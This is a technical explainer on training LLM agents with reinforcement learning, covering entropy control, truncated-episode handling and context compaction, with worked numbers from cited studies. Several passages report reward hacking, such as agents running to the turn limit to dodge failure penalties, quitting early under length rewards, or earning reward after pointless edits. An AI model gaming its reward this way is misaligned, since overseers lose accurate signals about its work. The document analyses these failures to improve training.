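An entropy bonus is strongest when the rewards give the policy little reason to prefer one token over another. Let $\lambda_H$ be the bonus coefficient and $Q(a)$ the expected reward after choosing token $a$. If those expected rewards stayed fixed, the best policy at that position would be

$$\pi(a)\propto e^{Q(a)/\lambda_H}$$

Suppose one token is right and each of 150,000 others lowers the expected reward by $D$. With $\lambda_H=0.01$, the right token's probability would settle at these values:

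| Reward lost by choosing a wrong token | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.97% |
| 0.12 | 52% |
| 0.10 | 13% |
| 0.08 | 2% |

Halving the penalty for a mistake from 0.20 to 0.10 takes the policy from almost always choosing the right token to mostly choosing wrong ones. The change is this sharp because 150,000 wrong tokens each gain a little probability, which adds up to a large total. With a coefficient of 0.001, the change happens at a penalty of about 0.012.

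One wrong token can have little effect on the reward when an agent has many turns to recover. As wrong tokens become more common, more episodes fail. If every attempt eventually fails, the rewards no longer counteract the entropy bonus, and entropy keeps rising.

The entropy bonus also weakens as the policy becomes more deterministic. For a choice between two tokens, the magnitude of its gradient with respect to the preferred token's logit is $0.22\lambda_H$ when that token has a probability of 80%, but only $0.0009\lambda_H$ at 99.99%. The bonus may therefore fail to restore entropy once the policy has collapsed, which could explain why a small bonus didn't prevent entropy collapse in Verma's runs.

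*EPO* (2025), a method for agents with sparse rewards, adds a smoothing term that keeps entropy close to its average from earlier in training. For example, with an average of 0.20 and limits at 80% and 120% of that average, the term would act when entropy fell below 0.16 or rose above 0.24. This addresses sudden changes, but a slow decline could still lower the average and the limits with it, so a trainer should also compare entropy with its value at the start of the run.

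### Changing entropy without restoring reasoning

Moving entropy to a healthy level doesn't necessarily make the reasoning depend on the task. *RAGEN-2* varied the KL coefficient, the entropy bonus and the strength of the reward-variance filter, then compared runs at the same training steps. Changing the KL and entropy settings affected the variety of reasoning within each task more than it affected the mutual information between task and reasoning. It rarely produced runs with both high mutual information and clearly better performance.

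A stronger KL penalty mainly kept the policy near its reference. Raising entropy too far made training unstable and performance collapsed. Stronger filtering raised both mutual information and success, so it is a better first choice against template collapse than tuning the KL or entropy coefficient.

These results are another reason to doubt that the KL and entropy terms cause template collapse.

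### T²PO: controlling uncertainty while the agent works

Wang, Cui and colleagues control uncertainty by intervening while the agent generates text. They argue that training becomes unstable when agents keep thinking without learning anything new or repeat unproductive turns, a failure they call hesitation.

Their signal combines entropy $H_t$ with a confidence score $C_t$, the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens. With the top two tokens, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a confidence of 0.69. A 99–1 split has an entropy of 0.06 and a confidence of 2.31. After scaling both measures to run from 0 to 1 over the response, giving $\tilde H_t$ and $\tilde C_t$, they compute

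$$M_t=0.4\,\tilde H_t+0.6\,(1-\tilde C_t)$$

By this formula, a higher $M_t$ means more uncertainty, although one passage of the paper describes it as greater certainty. The direction makes no difference to the first rule, which looks only at how much $M_t$ changes:

1. After a minimum number of tokens, the software averages the change in $M_t$ over a window of 15 or 20 tokens.
2. If the average is below 0.0001, it ends the thinking and opens the action section. It also does this when thinking reaches 450 tokens.
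3. The model then writes its action.

A flat signal can mean that the model has settled on an answer or is still confused, and the rule ends the thinking in both cases. The trainer should mask the tokens that the software inserts, since the policy didn't generate them.

The second rule compares the geometric mean of $M_t$ over each turn with that of the previous turn. If the two differ by less than 0.001, the software discards the new response and samples another from the same state, up to a fixed number of tries, before sending an action to the environment.

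This rule detects a change in uncertainty, which is only a rough sign of exploration. An agent could open two different products with similar uncertainty, or repeat the same search with different uncertainty. The formula also needs a small minimum value for $M_t$. Otherwise, a token with both the lowest entropy and the highest confidence has an $M_t$ of zero, which makes the geometric mean zero for the whole turn.

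Resampling also changes the distribution of the training data. If the software rejects 30% of responses from a state and resamples until it accepts one, each acceptable response becomes 1.43 times as likely as it is under the policy. An importance ratio computed from the ordinary token probabilities omits this factor.

### Results across seeds

Wang, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with three environment seeds per method, starting from models fine-tuned on their own successful episodes. The table gives mean success rates in per cent and the spread across seeds. T²PO updates its policy with GiGPO.

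| Method | WebShop, 4B | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 8B | ALFWorld, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.6 ± 4.1 | 77.4 ± 0.6 | 69.5 ± 8.0 | 80.7 ± 6.4 |
| GiGPO | 73.8 ± 3.0 | 80.5 ± 2.4 | 77.9 ± 4.9 | 85.2 ± 4.8 |
| GiGPO with dynamic sampling | 74.0 ± 8.2 | 80.9 ± 1.4 | 78.4 ± 5.1 | 89.1 ± 4.8 |
| T²PO | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 90.2 ± 1.4 | 82.4 ± 0.6 | 92.4 ± 1.4 |

T²PO had the highest mean in every column, and its WebShop success improved steadily on all three seeds. Its results also varied much less between seeds on WebShop and with the larger model on ALFWorld. With the smaller model on ALFWorld, T²PO varied about as much as GiGPO with dynamic sampling and more than GRPO. Three seeds can show that a baseline sometimes collapses but give only a rough estimate of how often.

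On search questions, the benefit was smaller. Averaging the scores listed for the seven question sets gives 47.1 for T²PO and 45.4 for GiGPO.

The WebShop ablations with the 4-billion-parameter model are harder to interpret:

| Thinking and turn control | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (GiGPO) | 73.8% |
| Turn rule only | 73.3% |
| Token rule only | 63.7% |
| Fixed thinking budget | 79.2% |
| Both rules | 81.6% |

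Used alone, neither rule improved on GiGPO, and the token rule scored 10 points lower. The two rules may depend on each other, but seed differences could also explain part of this pattern. Without the initial fine-tuning, the full method reached only 61.3%, so the uncertainty rules don't replace a good starting policy.

A fixed thinking budget came within 2.4 points of the full method's success rate, but its average task score, which includes partial credit, was lower (85.0 against 93.8). It is much easier to implement, so it is a sensible first experiment for an agent that overthinks.

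T²PO used about 25% fewer interaction turns on WebShop. This count excludes responses it discarded before they reached the environment, so a fair comparison should also include total generated tokens.

### Choosing what to change

The best control to adjust depends on what else is happening when entropy or performance changes.

| What the run shows | First change to try | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
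| Entropy falls and the upper clip often stops useful tokens | Raise the upper limit from 20% to 28% | Whether rare successful actions become more common |
| Entropy falls once most tasks succeed on every attempt | Add harder tasks, or a small KL penalty if the pool is fixed | Held-out success after the training reward levels off |
| Entropy falls with several updates per batch | Make one update per batch | Success at equal numbers of episodes and of updates |
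| Reward stalls while the policy stays very close to its reference | Lower or remove the KL penalty | Whether held-out success rises before entropy collapses |
| Entropy rises while success falls | Lower the entropy bonus | Text samples and the share of valid tool calls |
| Thinking gets longer without improving success | Set a fixed thinking budget | Success on tasks that need long reasoning |

Changing one control at a time makes the result easier to interpret. If entropy has already collapsed, the trainer may also need to return to an earlier checkpoint, because a new coefficient may not restore actions the policy no longer samples.

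## Episodes cut off by a time or length limit

A truncated episode has no final answer, so the trainer has to decide what the agent should learn from it. Suppose the agent in the fragrance example finds Britney Spears, then McComb, Mississippi, but uses its last action for another search instead of answering. *Search-R1* scores this episode 0, like any wrong answer, even though the first two searches were good and the agent would probably have answered correctly with one more action.

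### Termination and time limits

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguish two reasons an episode stops. A *termination* comes from the task itself, for example when an agent submits an answer or a simulated robot falls over. A *time limit* stops an episode that could have continued. They argue that the right way to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task.

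If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time it has left. In one toy problem, an agent can stay where it is and get no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, but the agent can't learn this without knowing when the last step is. A coding agent with one turn left faces a similar choice between submitting its patch and running another test.

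A language model can work out how many turns remain if it sees its full history and the limit never changes. It can't infer a time limit from the text, or a turn limit that the trainer raises in stages. The software should therefore include the remaining turns, tokens or minutes in every tool reply.

Other limits exist only to save compute during training. Checking whether the deployed agent will face the same limit helps identify them. An attempt that needs 21 turns is a failure if the deployed agent will have only 20, but a training limit of 20 merely interrupts that attempt if the agent will have 100.

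### When a critic can estimate the rest

For interrupted episodes, Pardo and colleagues use the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the critic's training target is

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination}\\ r+\gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

*Partial-episode bootstrapping* uses the critic's value estimate at the cut-off in place of the rewards that would have followed. Suppose the critic predicts 0.25 from the fragrance question alone and 0.90 when the limit stops the episode, with no reward earned so far. With $\gamma$ and the GAE parameter $\lambda$ both set to 1, the first search gets an advantage of $0.90-0.25=+0.65$. If the trainer treats the cut-off as a termination, its advantage is $0-0.25=-0.25$.

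Most evidence for bootstrapping at time limits comes from simulated robots. Pardo and colleagues used it to train a one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found that bootstrapping improved results significantly, especially on two tasks that often reach the time limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as standard practice when training on stored experience. Robots in such tasks usually earn some reward at every step, which gives the critic far more to learn from than one reward at the end of a long search.

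GRPO has no critic, so it can't use this method. PPO can, but only if the critic's predictions are reliable at the cut-off. If the trainer stops every episode at 20 turns, the critic has no training data from later turns. The risk is especially high when an agent gets stuck in a loop, such as repeating one search until the limit. If the critic wrongly values that state at 0.60, then with $\gamma=1$ the target is also 0.60, and training never corrects the error. With $\gamma=0.99$ per turn, the target is only 1% lower, so the correction is slow.

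A trainer can check the critic's predictions at the cut-off by letting about 5% of episodes run to twice the usual limit. If the critic predicts 0.60 at the usual limit but only 10% of those episodes later succeed, bootstrapping would reward the agent for getting stuck. A full context window is a harder case because there is no continuation to estimate unless the software can shorten the history.

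### Five rules for the same eight episodes

Without a critic, the trainer has to either assign a truncated episode a reward or leave it out of the update. The table shows the GRPO advantages under five rules for handling truncation, for a group of eight episodes in which two give correct answers, three give wrong answers and three are truncated.

| Rule for truncated episodes | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Push toward finishing |
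|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.40 |
| Remove before computing the baseline | +1.22 | −0.82 | None | 0 |
| Mask after computing the baseline | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Score as −0.5 | +1.61 | −0.11 | −0.96 | 0.90 |
| Score as −1 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 | 1.40 |

The last column shows how strongly the average update favours finishing a larger share of attempts at the same accuracy, ignoring clipping and the division by $\sigma$. It uses a formula from *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which the success rate is $Fa$, where $F$ is the share of attempts that finish and $a$ is the accuracy of those that do. Here $F=5/8$ and $a=2/5$.

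When truncation scores 0, the update increases $Fa$, so the push is $a=0.40$. When the trainer excludes truncated episodes from the loss and subtracts a baseline $b$ from the other rewards, the update increases $F(a-b)$, treating $b$ as a constant, so the push is $a-b$. If the trainer excludes truncated episodes before computing the baseline, $b$ equals $a$ and the push disappears. If it excludes them afterwards, $b$ equals $Fa$ and the push is $a(1-F)=0.15$, so the fraction of the original push that remains equals the truncation rate.

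Scoring truncated episodes as 0 discourages loops, but it penalises productive long attempts just as much. Averaging the loss over all tokens makes this worse. If finished episodes have 3,000 tokens and truncated ones have 8,000, the truncated episodes account for 73% of the total negative weight.

Removing truncated episodes from training leaves looping unpenalized. The agent can also avoid penalties for failure, because an attempt that is likely to fail gets −0.82 if it finishes and no penalty if it runs to the limit.

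Masking afterwards leaves advantages that sum to +1.73 instead of zero. If all eight attempts open with the same search, that search gets a net reward whether or not it helped. This can protect good first searches from the likelihood displacement described earlier, but it can also reinforce bad behavior that every attempt shares.

The averaging step also affects how much each episode counts. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to look for clues in long videos over several turns, computes the baseline first, then masks episodes that exceed the turn or context limit and divides by the number that remain. In this example, each remaining episode would count 1.6 times as much as it would with division by eight. If only one attempt finishes, the whole group's update depends on it.

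### Soft length penalties

*DAPO* includes two treatments for overlong answers. *Overlong filtering* masks truncated answers, while its soft length penalty lowers the reward gradually as an answer approaches the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the penalised reward as

$$r'=r-c\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\ell-L_{\text{safe}}}{L_{\max}-L_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the length at which the penalty starts, $L_{\max}$ is the limit and $c$ is the largest penalty. With a safe length of 24,000 tokens, a limit of 32,000 and $c=0.5$, a correct answer of 28,000 tokens earns 0.75 and a truncated answer earns −0.5.

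The gradual slope encourages the model to shorten an answer before it reaches the limit. But the last two rows of the earlier table show a side effect, assuming that all finished answers stay below the safe length. Wrong answers get almost no penalty with $c=0.5$, and they get a positive advantage with $c=1$ because the truncated episodes pull the group's average below zero.

The effect is worse in groups without a success. Suppose five attempts finish with wrong answers and three are truncated. If truncation also scores 0, all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. With any length penalty, however small, GRPO gives the wrong answers an advantage of +0.77 and the truncated episodes −1.29. When successes are rare, most of the training signal would favour quick wrong answers. A simple precaution is to apply the length penalty only in groups with at least one success.

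### What Skywork-OR1 found

He et al. (2025) compared the first three rules in single-turn training on maths problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, with sixteen attempts per problem and an 8K context. At the start of training, about 40% of the answers were truncated.

When truncated answers were scored as 0, total accuracy rose and truncation fell sharply. But accuracy among finished answers dropped sharply in the first 100 steps and then slowly recovered. Nearly all of the early improvement in total accuracy came from finishing more often.

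The set of finished answers changed, so accuracy could have dropped early on without the model getting worse at maths. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts finish and 30 of those are correct, which is 50%. If 30 more attempts on harder problems then finish and 9 are correct, accuracy among finished attempts falls to 43% (39 of 90).

By contrast, removing truncated answers before computing the baseline raised accuracy among finished answers, but it also raised the truncation rate and lowered total accuracy. He et al. call this a form of reward hacking. It would be expected from a rule that gives the model no incentive to finish. Masking truncated answers after computing the baseline gave results between those of the other two methods.

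All three models reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024 with a 32K-token limit at test time. In the main training run, which had no mask, average length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy at 32K. Accuracy and length both rose after He and colleagues raised the training limit. They therefore dropped masking from their recipe.

This is good evidence that penalising truncation need not permanently damage a model's ability to write long answers, but it is weaker evidence about agents. A maths model can often shorten its reasoning without losing anything, but an agent may have to read eight files to do its task.

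### Masking only some truncated answers

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tested partial masking in single-turn coding, mainly with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their rule masks an answer only if it meets four conditions:

- It reached the maximum length.
- It is correct or incomplete, not wrong.
- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them.
- A random draw selects it, for example 30% of the time.

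The rule applies the mask after computing the baseline, and repetitive answers still get their usual advantage. Masking every truncated answer made performance rise quickly and then decline. Masking fewer slowed the initial rise but led to a higher peak, and the conditional rule was more stable than full masking or no masking. Higher masking rates also made answer length grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30% of truncated answers made length grow about as fast as masking all of them.

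If the repetition check compares the two blocks token by token, it catches a loop only when the loop's length divides evenly into 128. It would catch a repeated 64-token passage but miss a repeated 50-token passage, and the trainer could then mask it. An agent trainer would do better to look for repeated tool calls with the same results, as described earlier.

### Evidence from agents

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B to fix software bugs. Its *compact filtering* extends overlong filtering to agents by masking episodes that reach the context limit, the step limit or a 20-minute timeout. In a comparison using Qwen3-14B, filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Together AI shows this result in a plot but does not report repeated runs.

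Its explanation is that masking avoids rewarding accidental successes. The reward comes from running tests on the repository, so an agent can fix the bug in its first ten steps, edit random files until the limit and still earn 1. Reinforcing that episode also reinforces the pointless edits. This is a good reason to withhold the reward from an agent that never submits, but scoring the episode as 0 would also do that, and the comparison doesn't show that masking is better.

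Together AI also reports that responses got shorter during training while the number of steps rose, and attributes this to the filter. The plot covers only a run with filtering, so the same change might have happened without the filter. The full agent's 42.2% success rate on SWE-bench Verified also reflects several other changes to GRPO.

*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a web research agent whose trainer leaves some failed episodes out of the loss, including those that reach the length limit without an answer. In preliminary experiments, training on all failures made runs much less stable and could lead to collapse after extended training. The instability might have little to do with truncation, because in search experiments by Wu, Xie and colleagues, weaker penalties helped even when the trainer applied them to good and bad searches alike. Masking an equal number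 of randomly chosen finished failures instead would show whether truncated episodes are especially harmful.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) found a similar benefit in supervised fine-tuning. About 35% of its agents' trajectories exceeded 32,768 tokens, and Qwen3-4B learned more from the complete trajectories alone than from a larger set that included shortened versions of the long ones. But supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy its examples, even when they lack an ending, whereas reinforcement learning can give a truncated episode a negative advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence about which reward to use.

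Masking can also remove too much of the batch. Verma turned on a recommended setting that masks truncated outputs, and learning stalled because most of his outputs were legitimately long and reached the cap. If 80% of attempts are truncated, about half of all groups of eight have fewer than two finished attempts. He solved this by raising the cap. In his search agent, accuracy on questions that need several searches rose by about 15 percentage points after he raised the turn limit to four. He attributes the gain to the agent having room to finish, but some of it may come from extra training, since he made the change in a resumed run.

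### Running on or giving up

The main objection to masking is that it removes the incentive to finish within the limit. Both single-turn studies support this. Truncation rose in the Skywork-OR1 run that removed truncated answers before computing the baseline, and masking more answers in the coding runs pushed answer lengths toward the limit. Defenders of masking reply that penalizing truncation teaches an agent to stop before its work is done.

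In the *EvoTrainer* runs described earlier, a reward for short episodes led the agent to stop after one turn, which supports that reply. However, that reward penalized every turn, even in successful episodes far from the limit. Scoring truncation as 0 is much milder because it gives no bonus for finishing early.

Penalties can shorten output even without a length term. *DISPO* (2026) found that overly strong updates against unlikely tokens in wrong maths answers drove both response length and accuracy toward zero. The paper varied the limits on the importance ratio, not the treatment of truncation, so the result applies to truncated episodes only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a trainer who penalises truncated episodes should also limit the size of negative updates.

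The best choice depends on why the episode stopped:

| Situation | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| The deployed agent will have the same limit | Score as 0 and show the agent its remaining budget |
| The deployed agent will have more room, and few episodes are truncated | Bootstrap with a reliable critic, or mask after the baseline |
| The episode ends in a loop | Score as 0, whatever the limit |
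| Most episodes reach the limit | Raise the limit or choose shorter tasks |
| A server or tool failed | Remove before the baseline |

The second row is the least certain because the agent evidence compares masking with no filtering, not with a length penalty. A better experiment would train the same agent under each rule in the earlier table, with several seeds, and test every model at both the training limit and twice that limit. The extra turns should help little if an agent has learned to give up early, and more if it was making progress when the limit stopped it.

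### What to log

Trainers should record why each episode ended: a submitted answer, the turn limit, the context limit, a timeout or a tool failure. If they record only a single truncation rate, a slow server can be mistaken for an agent stuck in a loop. According to Epoch AI, a coding benchmark also named DeepSWE makes a similar distinction in its scoring, counting context overflows and agent timeouts as failures but excluding infrastructure errors.

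The reward check can also have a time limit. Together AI gave each patch's tests five minutes to run during training, compared with 30 in the official evaluation. A correct patch whose tests take six minutes therefore scores 0. Compact filtering doesn't mask such an episode, because the agent itself never reached a limit.

It is also important to log success among finished episodes separately from total success, because the two can move in opposite directions.

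| Share finished | Success among finished | Total success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 90% | 50% → 43% | 30% → 39% | More of the hard attempts now finish |
| 60% → 40% | 50% → 60% | 30% → 24% | The agent runs to the limit on attempts likely to fail |
| 60% → 95% | 50% → 20% | 30% → 19% | The agent gives up early |
| 60% → 30% | 50% → 30% | 30% → 9% | The agent is looping or collapsing |

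These examples are invented. Reading some episodes is the only way to confirm the explanation. Measuring all three quantities on a fixed task set prevents a change in task difficulty from causing the same pattern. The log should also include the share of episodes each filter removes and the share of groups each filter leaves without a training signal.

The truncation rate should be logged at every step because it can change within a few steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a single-turn maths run showed its first unusual readings at step 361 and collapsed by step 365. Length, repetition and truncation all rose sharply, even among answers the checker marked correct. Checking the truncation rate every 50 steps would have missed the collapse until it was over.

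## Shortening the context during an episode

*Context compaction* replaces earlier parts of the trajectory with a shorter version so that a full context window doesn't end the episode. This makes training harder, because the model never has the whole episode in context at once. The trainer has to split the episode into pieces that match what the model had in context, choose which tokens to train on in each piece, and decide how to apply the final reward to each piece.

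### Splitting one episode into pieces

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, derived the gradient for an agent that summarises its own history. An episode with $K$ summaries has $K+1$ pieces, and

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\Big[R\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\ \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{piece }i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid c_t)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the final reward, $a_t$ is a response the model wrote, and $c_t$ is the context it read just before writing it. The gradient for the long episode is therefore the sum of ordinary gradients for pieces that each fit in the window, so existing training software can process them one by one.

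The same formula holds for other ways of shortening the history, as long as $c_t$ is the context the model actually read. The methods differ in what that context contains and which text the model writes itself.

| Method | What the policy sees | Tokens in the loss | How the final reward usually reaches each piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep recent tool output | All its earlier reasoning and actions, with placeholders for old tool output | Reasoning and actions | The same advantage for every turn |
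| Summarise | The task, the latest summary and the turns since then | Actions, plus the summaries if the policy wrote them | The same advantage for every piece |
| Fold finished subtasks | A short record of each finished subtask and the unfinished work in full | Actions and the records the policy wrote | The same advantage, unless the trainer scores subtasks separately |
| Slice | Early turns with placeholders for old observations, later turns in full | The model's messages in the later turns | A copy of the episode's reward for every slice |

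A trainer can also join the whole history into one long sequence and use an attention mask to hide whatever the model couldn't see when it wrote each response. Lu and colleagues say an earlier system, MEM1, does this. They point out that the joined history still has to fit in the training software's context, so it isn't clear that the approach can handle episodes that exceed it.

### Keeping only recent tool output

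Tool replies often take up most of an agent's context, so the simplest way to shorten it is to delete the old ones. *The Complexity Trap* (2025), which compares ways to manage the context of already trained agents, describes a rolling window that replaces a tool reply with a placeholder once it is more than $M$ turns old but keeps the agent's own reasoning and actions. With $M=10$, an agent at turn 25 can read the replies from turns 15 to 24 but sees placeholders for the replies from turns 1 to 14.

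Suppose the agent writes 200 tokens per turn and each reply it receives has 1,500. At turn 50, the full history has about 83,000 tokens, while the windowed history has about 25,000 plus the placeholders. The windowed history still grows by 200 tokens per turn, so this method only delays reaching the context limit.

Training on such episodes is awkward because the window moves at every turn. The context at turn 25 doesn't extend the context at turn 24, since one more reply has been replaced by a placeholder. The trainer therefore needs a separate context for almost every turn. In this example, those contexts total about 900,000 tokens for a 50-turn episode, roughly eleven times the length of the full transcript. Moving the window only once every ten turns avoids most of these extra tokens, because each context within a block of ten then extends the one before it.

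### Summaries that the agent writes

Lu and colleagues' method, SUPO, trains the agent to write its own summaries:

1. After each tool reply, the software checks whether the context has reached 95% of the window.
2. If it has, the software drops the latest action and its reply, then asks the model for a summary.
3. The next context contains only the original task and that summary.
4. The episode ends when the agent answers, takes 100 steps or uses up its allowed number of summaries.

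Dropping the latest reply prevents one long web page from pushing the summary out of the context window. This does little harm in search, where the agent can repeat the query, but it is riskier when actions change something. If the dropped action deleted a file, the summary can't include the deletion. In one CodeGym task, a tool compares two students' heights and adds 1 to a counter when the pair qualifies, so an agent that repeats a dropped call could count a pair twice.

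The table compares SUPO with ordinary GRPO. The SWE-bench Verified figures come from the poster for *Beyond the Context Window*, the version presented at a 2026 conference. In the second column, "4K × 8" means a 4K window and up to eight pieces.

| Test | Context, GRPO and SUPO | Success, GRPO | Success, SUPO | Tool calls, GRPO and SUPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | 32K; 4K × 8 | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.1; 54.7 |
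| BrowseComp-Plus (hard search questions) | 64K; 64K × 3 | 39.0% | 53.0% | 6.7; 19.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 32K; 32K × 10 | 48.0% | 55.0% | 27.8; 74.9 |

Only the CodeGym comparison lets both methods read the same total amount of text, and there SUPO solved four more of the 128 problems. In the other two tests, SUPO could read three or ten times as much text. Still, the extra text alone doesn't account for the whole gain. On BrowseComp-Plus, letting the untrained model summarise raised its score only from 28% to 31%. Training then added 22 points with summaries and 11 without.

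The summaries also improved. In a CodeGym task with thirteen students, the untrained model recorded that it had counted 28 pairs, but not which pairs it had compared. The trained model recorded a count of 41 and named the next pair to check. Its summary also gave a wrong last pair, but the next pair was consistent with the count. In a search task, both models found the article containing the answer, but only the trained one kept the names of the article's authors in its summary.

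Agents need training with the kind of compaction they will use. *ReSum* (2025) found that standard GRPO improved agents when they worked with their full history but not when they worked from summaries. *ReSum* also shares the final reward among the pieces of an episode between summaries. In a case study with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *ACM* (2026) found that context methods differed measurably only once the policy could sustain long episodes on hard tasks.

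### How the reward reaches a summary

SUPO computes one advantage per episode and gives it to every token in every piece, including the summaries. A tempting alternative is to treat each piece as a separate attempt when computing the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a group has two successful episodes of three pieces each and six failed ones of one piece each:

| Baseline computed over | Mean reward | Advantage, successful pieces | Advantage, failed pieces |
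|---|---|---|---|
| Eight episodes | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Twelve pieces | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Computing the baseline over pieces rather than episodes weakens the reward for long successes, which show the agent how to summarise well. This lowered SUPO's score from 47.7% to 42.1% on CodeGym and from 53.0% to 49.0% on BrowseComp-Plus. However, computing the baseline over episodes can also create an imbalance, because if the failures are the long episodes, their many pieces outweigh the short successes, much as long failures did under token averaging.

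SUPO also masks episodes that run out of steps or summaries before the agent answers. Without this mask, agents increasingly finished within one window, and success among episodes with a summary fell to zero. Lu and colleagues argue that the penalty for running out applies to everything in the episode, including good summaries. This is some evidence from agents for masking truncated episodes. But the mask doesn't guarantee that agents keep working longer. The GRPO baseline on BrowseComp-Plus also used it, and its tool calls still declined.

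Even with the mask, a shared advantage is a poor measure of any one summary's quality. A 300-token summary in an episode where the model wrote 30,000 tokens makes up 1% of the loss, and it gets the same advantage as a needless search in that episode. The summary's effect may not appear until dozens of turns later, when the agent needs a fact that the summary kept or dropped.

The trainer could test a summary by continuing the episode several times from it and several times from an alternative summary. If the better summary raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%, the trainer needs about 46 continuations from each for the difference to reach twice its standard error. That is far too many for routine training but feasible for checking a few summaries by hand.

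### Tracing credit to earlier turns

*ECHO* keeps separate findings instead of a single rolling summary. After each turn, the policy writes a short finding, and the software stores it with its turn number. When the context fills up, the policy picks the stored findings that look useful, and the software builds a new context from them and the most recent turns. The other findings remain in storage, so the policy can pick them at a later compaction.

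The turn numbers also determine credit. If a successful agent picked its findings from turns 3, 11 and 18, the positive advantage goes only to those three turns, their findings, the selection itself and the final stretch of the episode. Failed episodes get nothing, because the method discards negative advantages. This prevents a wrong final answer from penalising a good search, but it also means that pointless searches are never penalised directly.

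*ECHO* scored 43.4% on BrowseComp-Plus with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 36.1% for SUPO and 28.9% for GRPO. SUPO's episodes grew during training, with more tool turns, longer responses and more generation time. *ECHO* scored higher with fewer turns, so at least some of SUPO's extra turns were probably unnecessary. The two methods differ in both memory and credit rule, so the comparison doesn't show which kept *ECHO*'s episodes shorter. An agent can also select an irrelevant finding and still succeed, so selecting a finding doesn't prove that it helped.

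### Folding finished subtasks

Folding compresses a stretch of work once the agent has finished with it. For the fragrance question, an agent might spend twelve turns identifying the singer, then replace those turns with "The singer is Britney Spears" while keeping the rest of its work in full. *ECHO* lists FoldGRPO as a method in which the agent decides when to fold. In SUPO, the length of the context determines when compression happens. *ACM* describes the folds in another system, AgentFold, as text that the policy itself learns to write.

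Letting the agent choose when to fold its context makes compaction less likely to interrupt a half-finished calculation. But the agent then has to be trained to make that choice, and folding too early can delete details that a later subtask needs. The trainer also has to save the context from before and after each fold. If it computes the probability of the next action with the twelve deleted turns restored, it introduces the importance-ratio errors described earlier.

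When the whole episode gets a single advantage, the twelve turns inside the subtask share the credit or blame for everything that happens afterwards. The trainer could instead check each subtask's result, but that requires a reliable check for every kind of subtask.

### CUA-Gym's slices

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate desktop and web applications from screenshots. A 100-turn episode could reach about 200,000 tokens, but the context limit was 144,000, so they produced a training sample, or *slice*, every ten turns.

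Each slice contains the system message and every turn from the start of the episode to the end of the slice. The first slice keeps all its screenshots. In later slices, short placeholders replace the screenshots in more and more of the earliest turns, while the remaining turns stay in full. A 30-turn episode might give one slice for training on turns 1 to 10, a second for turns 11 to 20 with the first ten screenshots replaced, and a third for turns 21 to 30 with the first twenty replaced.

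The loss mask follows these rules:

- Tokens in the shortened opening part get no gradient.
- Screenshots, tool replies and user messages get no gradient anywhere.
- The model's messages in the later part get a gradient, unless they contain more than ten tool calls or lack a saved sampling probability.
- If a slice is still too long, the trainer replaces it with padding that has no effect on the update. This happened to fewer than 1% of slices.

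A missing sampling probability indicates that an older version of the policy generated the message. In an episode that spans a weight update, such messages would mostly be in the earlier turns, so this rule shifts training toward the later ones.

Every slice receives the full reward of its episode. Wang, Lu and colleagues treat the copies as extra views of the same advantage, which is reasonable if every response appears in the loss only once. If slices overlap, some responses count twice. If the trainer averages over slices, an episode with ten slices counts ten times as much as an episode with one.

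They argue that slicing is better than dropping the overflow, because success or failure often depends on the last turns, and training without them biases the policy toward early behaviour. If tokens were spread evenly over 100 turns, the first 72 would fit in the window and the last 28 would never enter the loss. Dropping the whole episode instead biases training toward tasks that finish quickly. Both biases are good reasons not to discard overflow, but measuring their size would require training agents under each rule.

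Their argument against summaries is weaker. They object that a summary requires an extra model call, varies in quality and loses the link between a screenshot and the coordinates of a click. But a placeholder also loses that link, along with everything else in the screenshot. If an invoice number appeared only on turn 5 and the agent never wrote it down, the number is missing from every later slice that hides turn 5.

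Anyone copying the method should also check what the agent saw during sampling, because training is consistent only if the sampling software hid the same screenshots at the same turns. Wang, Lu and colleagues say the agent keeps its last 100 turns in context, effectively the whole episode, which is hard to reconcile with slices that hide old screenshots.

### Do shared prefixes cause collapse?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), released a month after *CUA-GYM*, reports a result that seems to count against slicing. It trained a world model, which uses an agent's history and latest action to predict what the environment will return. A thirteen-turn trajectory can supply thirteen of these prediction tasks, whose prompts share long stretches of text. Training on all of them made the model collapse quickly, and using one randomly chosen turn per trajectory solved the problem.

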